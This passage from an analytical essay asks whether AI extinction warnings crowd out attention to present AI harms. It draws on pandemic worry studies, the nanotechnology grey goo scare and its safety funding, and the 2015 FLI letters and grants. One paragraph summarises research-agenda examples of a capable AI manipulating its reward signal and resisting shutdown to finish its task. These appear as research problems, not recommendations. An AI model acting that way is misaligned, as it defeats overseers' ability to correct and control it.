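The evidence against distraction is also weak in places. Extra investment could pay for work on present harms, but that doesn't mean it did. California's bills show that politicians can deal with current problems while people warn of extinction, but they don't show how many such bills would have passed without the warnings. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He therefore has a professional interest in the answer,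 though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

### Attention and worry during the pandemic

Psychologists have proposed that people have limited emotional resources for worry, a "finite pool of worry", so those who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. The related "finite pool of attention" hypothesis makes the same prediction about attention. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry about one threat spreads to others.

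COVID-19 allowed researchers to compare these ideas because it suddenly introduced a large new worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studied how attention to other threats, and worry about them, changed in the United States, Italy and China as COVID-19 spread. An earlier poster by the same team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes the data. Between December 2019 and August 2020, the team collected about 15,000 survey responses in six cities (New York, Dallas, Milan, Rome, Beijing and Shanghai), along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. They also surveyed about 5,000 Americans.

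As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. In the tweets and news articles, attention to terrorism also fell, while attention to the economy and unemployment rose. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

The supplementary tables for *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* show that, in the American survey, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, but with almost no change in worry about illegal immigration. Some of the link with climate change could exist because anxious people worry about everything. But the poster reports that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. The changes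 in attention were often small. As cases rose, people reported thinking about climate change slightly less, but the survey found no clear change in how often they discussed it.

The rise in attention to unemployment matters most for the distraction claim. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so journalists covering it had reason to cover unemployment too. Warnings of extinction from AI might likewise draw attention to present harms that people connect with them. Job loss is a likely example, because forecasts of extinction and of job loss both assume that AI will outperform people. The link to harm from AI companions is less obvious, since a chatbot can hurt a lonely user without being especially capable.

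A pandemic is also a much stronger stimulus than a warning. COVID-19 closed schools and killed people the respondents knew, while most people encounter the risk of extinction from AI only in headlines. Warnings about AI could have far smaller effects on other concerns, in either direction, so survey experiments that show people AI headlines test those effects more directly.

Other research on the finite pool of worry is mixed. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. They rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews evidence for and against the idea. Concern about climate change seems to have dropped during recessions in Britain and the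 United States. During the pandemic, it dipped slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe survey experiments in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with messages about the climate alone. Respondents might have supported these policies less without worrying less about the climate. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* suggests that people facing an acute threat may deliberately give slower dangers lower priority.

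How a person sees one threat may also affect how much they worry about others. In an online survey of 434 US adults in February 2021, those who considered COVID-19 more severe were more concerned about climate change, while those who felt more susceptible to the virus were less concerned. Perhaps people worry less about other problems when they feel personally at risk, but more when they consider a threat grave. A single survey of this size, taken at one point in time, can't establish that. The distinction would also be hard to apply to AI, because a reader who believes Christiano's warning would see the danger as both severe and personal.

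Attention and worry may also be more closely linked over longer periods. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If the reverse holds, people who stop hearing about a harm will gradually worry about it less. The nine months that Sisco and colleagues studied in the six cities may have been too short to detect this.

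### Competition for public space

Institutions often have stricter limits than emotions do. In *The rise and fall of social problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) proposed a model in which problems compete for attention in "public arenas", such as the news media. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A front page has room for only a few stories, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. In the model, problems also need sustained drama to keep public attention.

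The result is a hierarchy. According to a later summary by Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach celebrity status and attract a great deal of attention. A larger number keep some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain it, while most remain little noticed.

The model includes growth as well as competition, because the arenas are linked. A newspaper investigation can prompt a hearing, which gives other newspapers something to report. Hilgartner and Bosk argued that the tension between growth and limited capacity produces successive waves of problem definitions. People might define the problem with AI as bias one year, extinction the next and unemployment the year after.

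Present harms from AI therefore compete for public attention at two levels. AI competes with housing, crime and other subjects, and each danger from AI competes with the others for whatever attention AI receives. A warning of extinction could help AI replace housing on the front page and, in the same week, shift coverage of AI from bias to extinction.

### Total attention and its share

The two levels combine in a simple formula:

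Attention to present harms = total attention to AI × present harms' share of it

In an invented example, newspapers publish 100 stories about AI each month, and 70 of them concern present harms. After a series of extinction warnings, the total rises to 180, of which 90 concern present harms. The share of stories about present harms falls from 70% to 50%, but their number rises by 20. With 180 stories in total, the number would fall below the original 70 only if the share dropped below about 39%.

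Whether the warnings helped depends on how many stories about present harms newspapers would have published without them. If the warnings caused the whole increase, they added 20 stories about present harms. But new products and layoffs might have raised the total to 180 anyway. With the share still at 70%, newspapers would then have published 126 stories about present harms, 36 more than they did. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or growing interest in AI ethics as evidence against the distraction claim, but for the same reason, interest could hold steady or grow even if the warnings crowded some of it out.

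Total attention to AI cannot always grow. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI, more alarm among its members does not add days. If the share for present harms falls from 70% to 50%, hearings on those harms get five days instead of seven. Parliament could create a second committee, but that takes time and political will.

A rise in total coverage of present harms can also hide a fall in coverage of one of them. Suppose that the original 70 stories included 30 about job loss, 20 about AI companions and 20 about autonomous weapons, and that the later 90 included 65 about job loss, 20 about AI companions and 5 about autonomous weapons. Coverage of autonomous weapons would have fallen by three-quarters even though the total rose.

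## The grey goo scare and research on nanoparticle safety

Nanotechnology went through a similar dispute in the early 2000s. Newspapers took up the fear that microscopic self-copying machines would one day consume the planet, while toxicologists were starting to ask whether nanoparticles (particles less than 100 nanometres across) could harm the people who made and used them. If the distraction claim holds in general, fear of the machines should have drawn attention or money away from research on the particles. Governments recorded what they spent, so we can check part of this.

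### From Drexler's replicators to *Prey*

The engineer Eric Drexler described the machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "molecular assemblers" that would build products atom by atom, precisely and without pollution, a process he called molecular manufacturing. A single assembler would be far too small to make anything useful, so it would first have to build copies of itself. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, quote his arithmetic. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds to build, one assembler becomes more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, having consumed it as raw material. This outcome became known as grey goo.

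Drexler meant the scenario to make people more careful. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he recalled fearing that the public would be so taken with nanotechnology's benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that it would ignore the dangers. He therefore sketched a worst case for newcomers to consider alongside the benefits.

For more than a decade, few people outside a circle of enthusiasts discussed grey goo. In 2000, Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay urging limits on the development of powerful new technologies. Newspapers around the world then began to use grey goo to illustrate the dangers of nanotechnology. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) drew more attention to the idea, although its runaway swarms were organisms that scientists had created with nanotechnology.

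By then nanoscientists had a lot of funding to lose. In 2001 the United States had set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal research in the field. When *Prey* appeared, the nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl warned that if enough senators heard from frightened readers, "it could have a real impact on our funding".

### The Big Down and the Prince of Wales

Some people were already worried about nanoparticles. In January 2002 Munich Re, which insures other insurers, published a report on nanotechnology's risks and received very little response. In March scientists from a federally funded centre at Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that manufactured nanomaterials might accumulate in the human body. In July the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technologies, called for a halt to the production of these materials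 until scientists knew more about their effects on the environment.

ETC Group's *The Big Down* (January 2003) divides nanotechnology into four steps, from the production of nanoparticles to "Gray Goo and Green Goo?". According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group demanded a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and an end to all research on molecular manufacturing. The group later pointed out in *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing. The rest covered topics such as the health effects of nanoparticles, employment and technology monopolies.

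But the campaigners also used the more dramatic fears. ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), a newsletter from the same month, called grey goo a plausible outcome of nanotechnology and also warned of "green goo", engineered living material running out of control. Ausman, one of the managers of the Rice centre, told a reporter in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first group outside science to address the toxic effects of nanomaterials. He was dismayed that it was also warning of green goo, which he considered science fiction.

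On 27 April 2003 the front page of *The Mail on Sunday* carried the headline "Charles: 'Grey Goo' Threat to the World". News reports traced the Prince of Wales's concerns partly to *The Big Down*, and an ETC staff member said the prince had ordered several copies. British readers had already met the idea in a *Daily Mail* story, which GMWatch's *NANOBIOTECH COMES ALIVE!/GREYGOO ARMAGEDDON* (2003) reposted in January.

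Prominent scientists and politicians attacked the Prince. Harry Kroto, a co-discoverer of the carbon molecules called buckyballs, accused him of "a complete disconnection from reality". Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, publicly denied that grey goo was feasible. Two days after the headlines, the ETC Group (2003) tried to bring the discussion back to nanoparticles. It argued that if the public couldn't trust the industry to develop nanoparticles safely, the industry would have no credibility on more advanced applications. In a later newsletter, the group complained that the industry and its friends were pretending that the problems existed only in the far future or in science fiction. The campaigners therefore feared being discredited, because their opponents could respond to questions about toxic particles by ridiculing the idea of killer robots.

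*The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (Anderson, Allan and colleagues, 2005) studied how national newspapers presented the field in this period, with particular attention to the Prince's intervention. *Nanotechnology in the news* (Petersen, Anderson and colleagues, 2006), a related article by the same team, examined national newspapers from 1 April 2003 to 30 June 2004. Because that period starts only 26 days before the headlines about the Prince, the article can show how newspapers wrote about nanotechnology during the scare, but not whether nanoparticles received more or less coverage than before. A better test would count articles on grey goo and on nanoparticles separately, from about 2001 onwards.

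### Scientists' fear of public fear

Many nanoscientists were less worried about grey goo than about the public's reaction to it. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported that they dreaded the public rejecting nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified crops. It called concern about nanoparticles reasonable but said scientists found the fear of self-copying robots ridiculous. In Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004), Stanley Williams, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, called a hostile public the biggest danger facing the field.

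There was little sign of such hostility. Research for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found that only 29% of the British public recognised the word "nanotechnology", and that those who did were generally positive about it. In a 2006 article, Arie Rip argued that nanotechnologists attributed far more fear to the public than surveys had found. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post about the article, calls this "nanophobia-phobia". Rip's most telling example was that many insiders expected a film of *Prey* to set off a major backlash. They also believed, wrongly in Rip's view, that the public had first welcomed genetically modified organisms and then turned against them.

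The scientists' denials may have helped to keep grey goo in the news. When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, it found that most pages about the threat came from promoters of nanotechnology and from scientists complaining that the public had misunderstood it. The group had an interest in blaming them, so its count may be biased, but the complaints did continue after the scare. Milburn's *Digital Matters* gives the example of NanoMission, a video game that a British company developed with several nanoscientists and first released as a demo in 2007. The makers hoped to turn public opinion away from "nano submarines and robots". In the game, a player who chooses a tiny submarine to fight cancer soon loses it to the patient's immune system.

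Fear of a backlash could also benefit research on nanoparticle safety. Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice centre, told Congress on 9 April 2003 that the history of genetically modified organisms showed why scientists should study nanotechnology's risks early. She later told Physics Today that testing whether a particle is toxic makes nanotechnology "more powerful". Scientists who agreed with her had a reason to support safety research even if the public wasn't frightened. But Colvin testified 18 days before the headlines about the Prince, and her example was modified crops. Grey goo may have added to a fear of public rejection that scientists already had.

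### The British inquiry and its budget

In June 2003, less than two months after the headlines, the British government commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) suspected that Lord Sainsbury wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

The Prince published his own view on 11 July 2004, shortly before the study appeared. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and didn't believe that self-copying robots would devour the planet. He complained that only about 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions, which "certainly doesn't inspire confidence". He also asked who would lose when new products displaced existing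 technologies.

The ETC Group distanced itself from grey goo in the same month. Rip and van Amerom report that the group denied ever having spoken of grey goo, which is hard to reconcile with its January 2003 newsletter. They suggest that the group and the Prince may have used the idea to attract attention to other risks, and dropped it once it threatened to isolate them. This is an inference about motives, and it contradicts the Prince's own account.

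The two academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) on 29 July. They called for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for regulation of people's exposure to them. They also wanted caution about releasing nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more. They thought grey goo was not worth researching because they saw molecular manufacturing as fiction. Corporate Watch concluded that the report had vindicated the critics.

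The government responded in March 2005. According to Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament, it promised to review safety regulations, set up a group to coordinate research and consult industry on how companies could disclose their safety tests. The academies had also asked for £5–6 million a year for ten years to develop the methods and instruments needed to test nanomaterials. The government's own advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, reviewed its progress in *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007). According to Times Higher Education, they found that the government had spent only £600,000 a year over five years on toxicology and on health and environmental effects, compared with £90 million on research into new applications in 2004 alone.

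The academies had already complained in the Royal Society's two-year review, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), that Britain had lost its early lead in responsible development because of a lack of progress on these risks. The inquiry had put nanoparticles firmly on the official agenda but brought little money for research.

### Drexler and the American nanotechnology act

In the United States, the scare did lasting damage to Drexler's own field. His main opponent, the Nobel Prize-winning Rice University chemist Richard Smalley, argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms precisely and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers, and that living cells assemble molecules all the time. When the two debated in print in December 2003, Smalley also accused him of "scaring our children". The exchange settled little,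 but officials, businesses and many scientists treated it as a victory for Smalley.

Congress was then completing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House had passed a version calling for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, how soon it might arrive. Nanoscientists protested, and the final version instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a known process in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. Mark Modzelewski, head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

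According to Rip and van Amerom, the act still allowed government studies of grey goo, but no agency began one. American programmes on the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology also left out molecular manufacturing.

In 2004 Drexler tried to separate his ideas from the scare. With Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to build a runaway replicator, which would be difficult. Phoenix and Drexler considered military use a more immediate threat. Opponents presented the paper as an admission that grey goo had been a fantasy, and many journalists repeated this. Drexler still maintained that runaway replication was physically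 possible.

He also called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" that had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues. He wrote that if he could go back, he would choose a less catchy name.

Drexler's complaint offers little support for the idea that a distant danger crowds out a present one. He named research paths and strategic competition as the neglected issues, and he was thinking of what governments and companies might do with molecular manufacturing once it existed. If he was right, one long-term fear had crowded out another. A similar case in AI would be a researcher who worries about governments using superhuman AI to seize power and complains that everyone talks instead about AI killing humanity by accident.

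### American spending on safety research

In *Environmental Risks of Nanotechnology*, Dunphy Guzmán, Taylor and Banfield (2006) examined the purposes of the research grants that the NNI coordinated from 2000 to 2004. All environmental research together received $88.2 million, or 2.7% of total funding. Most of this went to beneficial uses, such as cleaning up pollution, and to basic science. Studies of how manufactured nanoparticles might affect people or the environment received only 0.5% of total funding.

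Before 2003 these studies had received only one award, which was part of the funding for the Rice centre. In 2003 the EPA gave two grants of about $100,000 each. In 2004 there were 17 awards, worth about $13.7 million in total, and 12 of them came from a new EPA programme on the effects of manufactured nanomaterials. These figures slightly exaggerate how sudden the change was, because they count multi-year grants in the year of the award. One Defense Department grant for toxicology accounts for $5.5 million of the 2004 total.

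Official figures for spending on risk research also rose. *A proposal to increase federal funding of nanotechnology risk research* (Denison, 2005) cites a government estimate of $8.5 million for the 2004 fiscal year, less than 1% of the NNI's budget. Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense, called for at least $100 million a year. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2008) reported $37.7 million for the 2006 fiscal year, or 3% of federal nanotechnology research spending.

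How much of this increase was real depends on what counts as safety research. An independent estimate cited by the Pew Charitable Trusts put 2005 spending on "highly relevant" risk research at $11 million, or about $30 million if research of more general relevance is included. The NNI put its own spending at $40 million. For 2004, Physics Today reported that 11% of the NNI's $961 million budget went to research on health and the environment. That would be about $106 million, or 12 times the government estimate that Denison cites. The higher figure probably includes work on using nanotechnology in medicine or to clean up pollution. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) called for better guidance so that agencies would report safety research accurately.

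| Year | Spending on nanoparticle safety | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | None | Awards for studies of manufactured nanoparticles' environmental effects (Dunphy Guzmán and colleagues) |
| 2001 | $2.3 million (one award) | Same |
| 2002 | None | Same |
| 2003 | $0.2 million (two awards) | Same |
| 2004 | $13.7 million (17 awards) | Same |
| 2004 fiscal year | $8.5 million | Government estimate (Denison) |
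| 2005 | $11 million | "Highly relevant" research only (Pew Charitable Trusts) |
| 2006 fiscal year | $37.7 million | Research that agencies reported as mainly about safety (GAO) |

The first five rows use the same definition and show a clear increase in spending in the year after the headlines. Rows from different sources aren't directly comparable, so they can't show exactly how fast spending grew.

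### Did grey goo help or hurt?

These figures don't fit a strong version of crowding out. Research on nanoparticle safety grew from almost nothing while newspapers were most interested in grey goo. It might have grown faster without the scare, but there is no obvious sign that the scare held it back. For a few weeks in spring 2003, though, grey goo probably did crowd out nanoparticles on British front pages, since it provided the headlines despite filling only four pages of an 80-page report.

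Concern about nanoparticle safety may also have crowded out other social concerns. Rip and van Amerom describe how, by about 2004, most of those involved had agreed that nanoparticles were the most urgent risk. Some critics then objected that this focus was too narrow. *The Big Down* had also discussed jobs and monopolies, and the Prince had asked who would lose from new products, but toxic particles dominated the agenda that emerged. Attention to a present danger can therefore displace other concerns too. In AI, lawmakers who concentrate on chatbot safety might likewise neglect job loss.

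Concern about nanoparticles did lose credibility in 2003. In July the environmental group Greenpeace published a report that saw promise in nanotechnology and didn't call for a moratorium. Modzelewski still called it "industrial terrorism", and Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House science committee, suggested that its authors were extreme. But by 2005 Boehlert was calling for more money for research on nanotechnology's risks. Concern about nanoparticles had recovered within two years, although Drexler's reputation among mainstream nanoscientists had not. Grey goo may not explain the early hostility, because companies had their own reason to attack anyone who might restrict their products.

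The case for mobilisation rests partly on two reports by insurers. Munich Re's warning in January 2002 got almost no response, but a similar report by its competitor Swiss Re in May 2004 drew worldwide attention. Rip and van Amerom think Swiss Re's report would have had little effect two years earlier. The scare came between the two reports and may have made officials and journalists more willing to listen. But toxicologists had also presented new findings by 2004, and Swiss Re compared nanotubes with asbestos, which had cost insurers enormous sums. Rip and van Amerom's history draws partly on blogs, newsletters and their own experience of the field, so it is better evidence of the order of events than of their causes.

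The funding record has the same weakness. Dunphy Guzmán and colleagues thought that more agencies were reporting safety research in 2004 because of growing public concern, but they didn't test this. In March 2002, eight months before *Prey* appeared, the EPA had already heard that nanomaterials might accumulate in the body, so it might have funded the same grants even without the grey goo scare.

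The scare may also have mobilised people to work on nanoparticle safety by making concern about nanoparticles look moderate. Scientists who dismissed grey goo could support toxicology to show that they weren't complacent. Williams, for example, told Physics Today that "no one with half a brain" took grey goo seriously, but he also accepted that nanotechnology raised "potential issues" and said that researchers were working on them. In October 2004 Rice University founded a council on the risks of nanoparticles. Companies such as DuPont and L'Oréal sponsored it, and its members included campaign groups. The companies and campaign groups could cooperate partly because both had by then rejected grey goo.

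The Prince's intervention caused the greatest stir in Britain, but the British government spent an average of £600,000 a year on safety research while American spending grew by millions of dollars. This suggests that the frightening headlines influenced Britain's decision to hold an inquiry more than they influenced research budgets. The comparison is weak, though, because the United States spent far more on nanotechnology in general, and British spending may have risen after 2003, which the average would not show.

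A better comparison would need a country with the same toxicology findings and a similar research budget but no grey goo scare. Without one, nobody can say how much nanoparticle research governments would have funded if the scare hadn't happened. The increase shows that the scare didn't stop such research altogether, but it may have helped, slowed the growth somewhat, or made no difference.

The case is also an imperfect guide to AI. Leading nanoscientists dismissed grey goo, and the man who first described it came to regard it as a distraction, which let public debate move on by about 2004. But leading AI researchers and the heads of AI companies are among those warning of an AI takeover. Their involvement should make it harder to use the warnings to discredit other concerns about AI, but it also means the warnings could compete with present harms for attention for much longer than grey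 goo did.

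## The two open letters of 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that works to reduce existential risks, published two open letters about AI. In January it called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and in July for a ban on autonomous weapons. Many leading AI researchers signed one or both letters. Some were therefore asking the world to prepare for superhuman AI and also to deal with a much nearer harm.

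### The January letter and its attachment

At the start of January the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks about the future of AI. It released the letter on 11 January, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It says that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should look for ways to avoid "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence, weapons or unemployment.

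The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, SpaceX and Tesla head Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis. Huw Price and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, also signed.

The details were in an attachment, later published in a journal as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It divided the research into short-term and long-term priorities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark began with the economy, asking for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and for studies of policies such as retraining and a basic income. They warned that the inequality resulting from automation might follow lines of race, class and gender.

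"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" next discusses law and ethics, including privacy. It says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also asks whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether they might start wars by accident, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them.

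The remaining short-term priorities were technical, and Russell and colleagues sorted them under four headings:

- verification, or whether engineers built the system correctly;
- validity, or whether they built the right system;
- security against attackers;
- control, or whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

The long-term part uses the same headings. Under validity, for example, the short-term problem is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term version is a very capable system that learns from rewards and finds a way to manipulate the reward signal. Under control, the short-term problem is how to keep people in charge of vehicles and weapons. In the long term, a system might resist being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task.

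The long-term research was thus largely an extension of the short-term research, which fits Brauner and Chan's later argument about shared causes. Russell and colleagues defended the long-term part by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire is more than negligible. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

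By a rough word count, short-term priorities take up between half and three-fifths of the research agenda. Less than half of that short-term section concerns the economy, law and ethics, and autonomous weapons get a single paragraph. The journal version is not the document originally attached to the letter, but the original also included the weapons questions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed them and quoted several in *Artificial intelligence research call* (January 2015).

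### Where Musk's money went

Four days after the letter appeared, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reported that most of it would pay for technical work on AI and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round, and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought there were more good proposals than the $6 million would cover. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute named 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants on 1 July.

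The Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2016), lists the amounts. They add up to $6.7 million, although the institute gave the total as $7.1 million. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the projects, so they can be sorted by subject. The first row of the table contains projects whose main subject is the economy, weapons or legal liability. The second contains projects whose title or summary mentions AI that matches or exceeds human ability in general, not only at a task such as chess. No project met both conditions.

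| Subject | Projects | Money | Share of money | Approximate share of the research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, weapons or law | 5 | $0.60 million | 9% | A quarter (including ethics and privacy) |
| AI at or above human level | 12 | $2.88 million | 43% | Two-fifths |
| Everything else, mostly technical research on reliability | 20 | $3.23 million | 48% | A third |

Long-term projects received nearly five times as much as projects on the economy, weapons or law. Over half of the long-term money, $1.5 million, went to one Oxford-Cambridge centre led by Nick Bostrom, which planned to study policies for superhuman AI. Without that centre, the average grant was about $125,000 for long-term projects and $120,000 for those in the first row.

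A different rule would change these figures somewhat. A planned code of ethics for AI researchers and a series of workshops that touched on autonomous weapons could go in the first row, which would then have 13% of the money. Three more projects on how machines might learn what people want could go in the second, raising its share to 47%. Long-term projects would still have received at least three times as much as those in the first row.

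But long-term research received about the same share of the money as it had of the agenda. Research on the economy, weapons and law received a much smaller share of the money than of the agenda, and the difference went to technical research. One technical project aimed to make AI systems cautious in situations their designers had not anticipated, and another to make robots explain their decisions. If anything crowded out research on jobs and weapons here, it was mainly computer science, which Musk's terms had favoured from the beginning. Economists and lawyers may also have submitted few proposals, but outsiders cannot check because the funders did not publish the rejected ones.

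The grants are also modest evidence of mobilisation. Open Philanthropy classed the programme as work on global catastrophic risks but was pleased that the winners included research on the economy and on weapons. Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of war at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons requires and to build a public database of semi-autonomous weapons. In the project summary, Roff called the link between AI and weapons "a pressing issue now". Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington to put the future of work on the national agenda. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the 37 projects would have found money elsewhere, so this work may not all be due to the programme.

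Even a project on a present harm could be highly speculative. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, received $76,318 to study tax policy during the transition to a fully automated economy, in which most people might be unemployed.

As with membrane technology, a broad label let researchers with different interests share the money, but it did not help everyone. None of the 37 summaries is about discrimination by AI systems already in use, or about people who become attached to chatbots. The omission of chatbot attachment is easy to understand, since few people had such attachments in 2015, but the omission of discrimination is harder to excuse.

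In a later assessment, Open Philanthropy cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the programme. It also thought the grants had made AI safety a more respectable subject for academics, though it was unsure how large that benefit was or how much of it came from its own contribution.

### The July letter on autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, presented the second letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covers armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description, but not drones whose human pilots choose the targets.

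The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if one major military power developed them, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords who wanted to kill a particular ethnic group could get them. The signatories wanted a ban before an arms race began. They accepted that machines could spare the lives of soldiers on the side that used them, but thought this would also make it easier to go to war.

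The weapons' low cost makes them more dangerous but also makes a ban harder to enforce. Russell and colleagues had asked in their research agenda whether a ban "can practically be enforced", and the July letter does not answer this question. One of the letter's backers tried to answer it in The Conversation (2015), arguing that under a ban, anyone who wanted such weapons would have to develop them because there would be none to buy.

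The signatories also feared for their own field, because AI weapons could cause "a major public backlash against AI" and deprive society of AI's benefits. Nanoscientists had also feared a backlash, but they mostly responded by ridiculing grey goo, whereas these AI researchers asked governments to prohibit the weapons that might frighten people.

Opposition to autonomous weapons was already organised before the letter. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a 50-page report against them in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). That October, ICRAC's *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013) announced a similar appeal from more than 270 engineers, roboticists and other experts. By the summer of 2015, diplomats had held two meetings of experts under a United Nations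 weapons convention, and the campaign had 54 member organisations in 25 countries, according to a campaign member's article in Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter's aim was to "help move the UN talks along".

The letter brought many more experts to the cause. It had 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics, according to a copy that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated. About eleven times as many experts signed it as signed the 2013 appeal, although the two appeals may have counted experts differently. In *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), the campaign named Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at Google DeepMind among the signatories. Musk, Hawking and Tegmark also signed.

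Work on long-term risk seems to have helped with this. Roff, who belonged to one of the campaign's founding organisations, had spoken about autonomous weapons at the Puerto Rico conference. The institute said in its annual report that the success of the January letter prompted two more, the one on weapons and another on the digital economy, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which warned about growing inequality. If this account is right, a letter from people concerned with existential risk led to campaigns on two nearer harms within a year. But the institute wrote the report partly for its donors, and Russell, Roff and Brynjolfsson were already working on these subjects, so the January letter may have given them a mailing list and an example to follow more than a reason to act.

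A letter could also attract support without appealing to fear of superhuman AI. By the end of 2015, the weapons letter had about 21,000 signatures, the January letter 8,600 and the economy letter 1,050. Signatures are a poor measure of worry because they depend on publicity and on who is asked to sign. Still, the weapons letter, which focused on one near-term harm, drew more signatures than the January letter, which had a broader agenda. The economy letter, which covered job loss and inequality, drew far fewer than either.

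### Crawford and Calo's blind spot

The best-known criticism from this period appeared in *Nature* in October 2016. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They wrote that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were relying on AI, but there was no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people.

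One of their examples was a ProPublica investigation, which found that algorithms used by judges wrongly labelled black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Another was a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia would develop complications. It instructed doctors to send people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further treatment.

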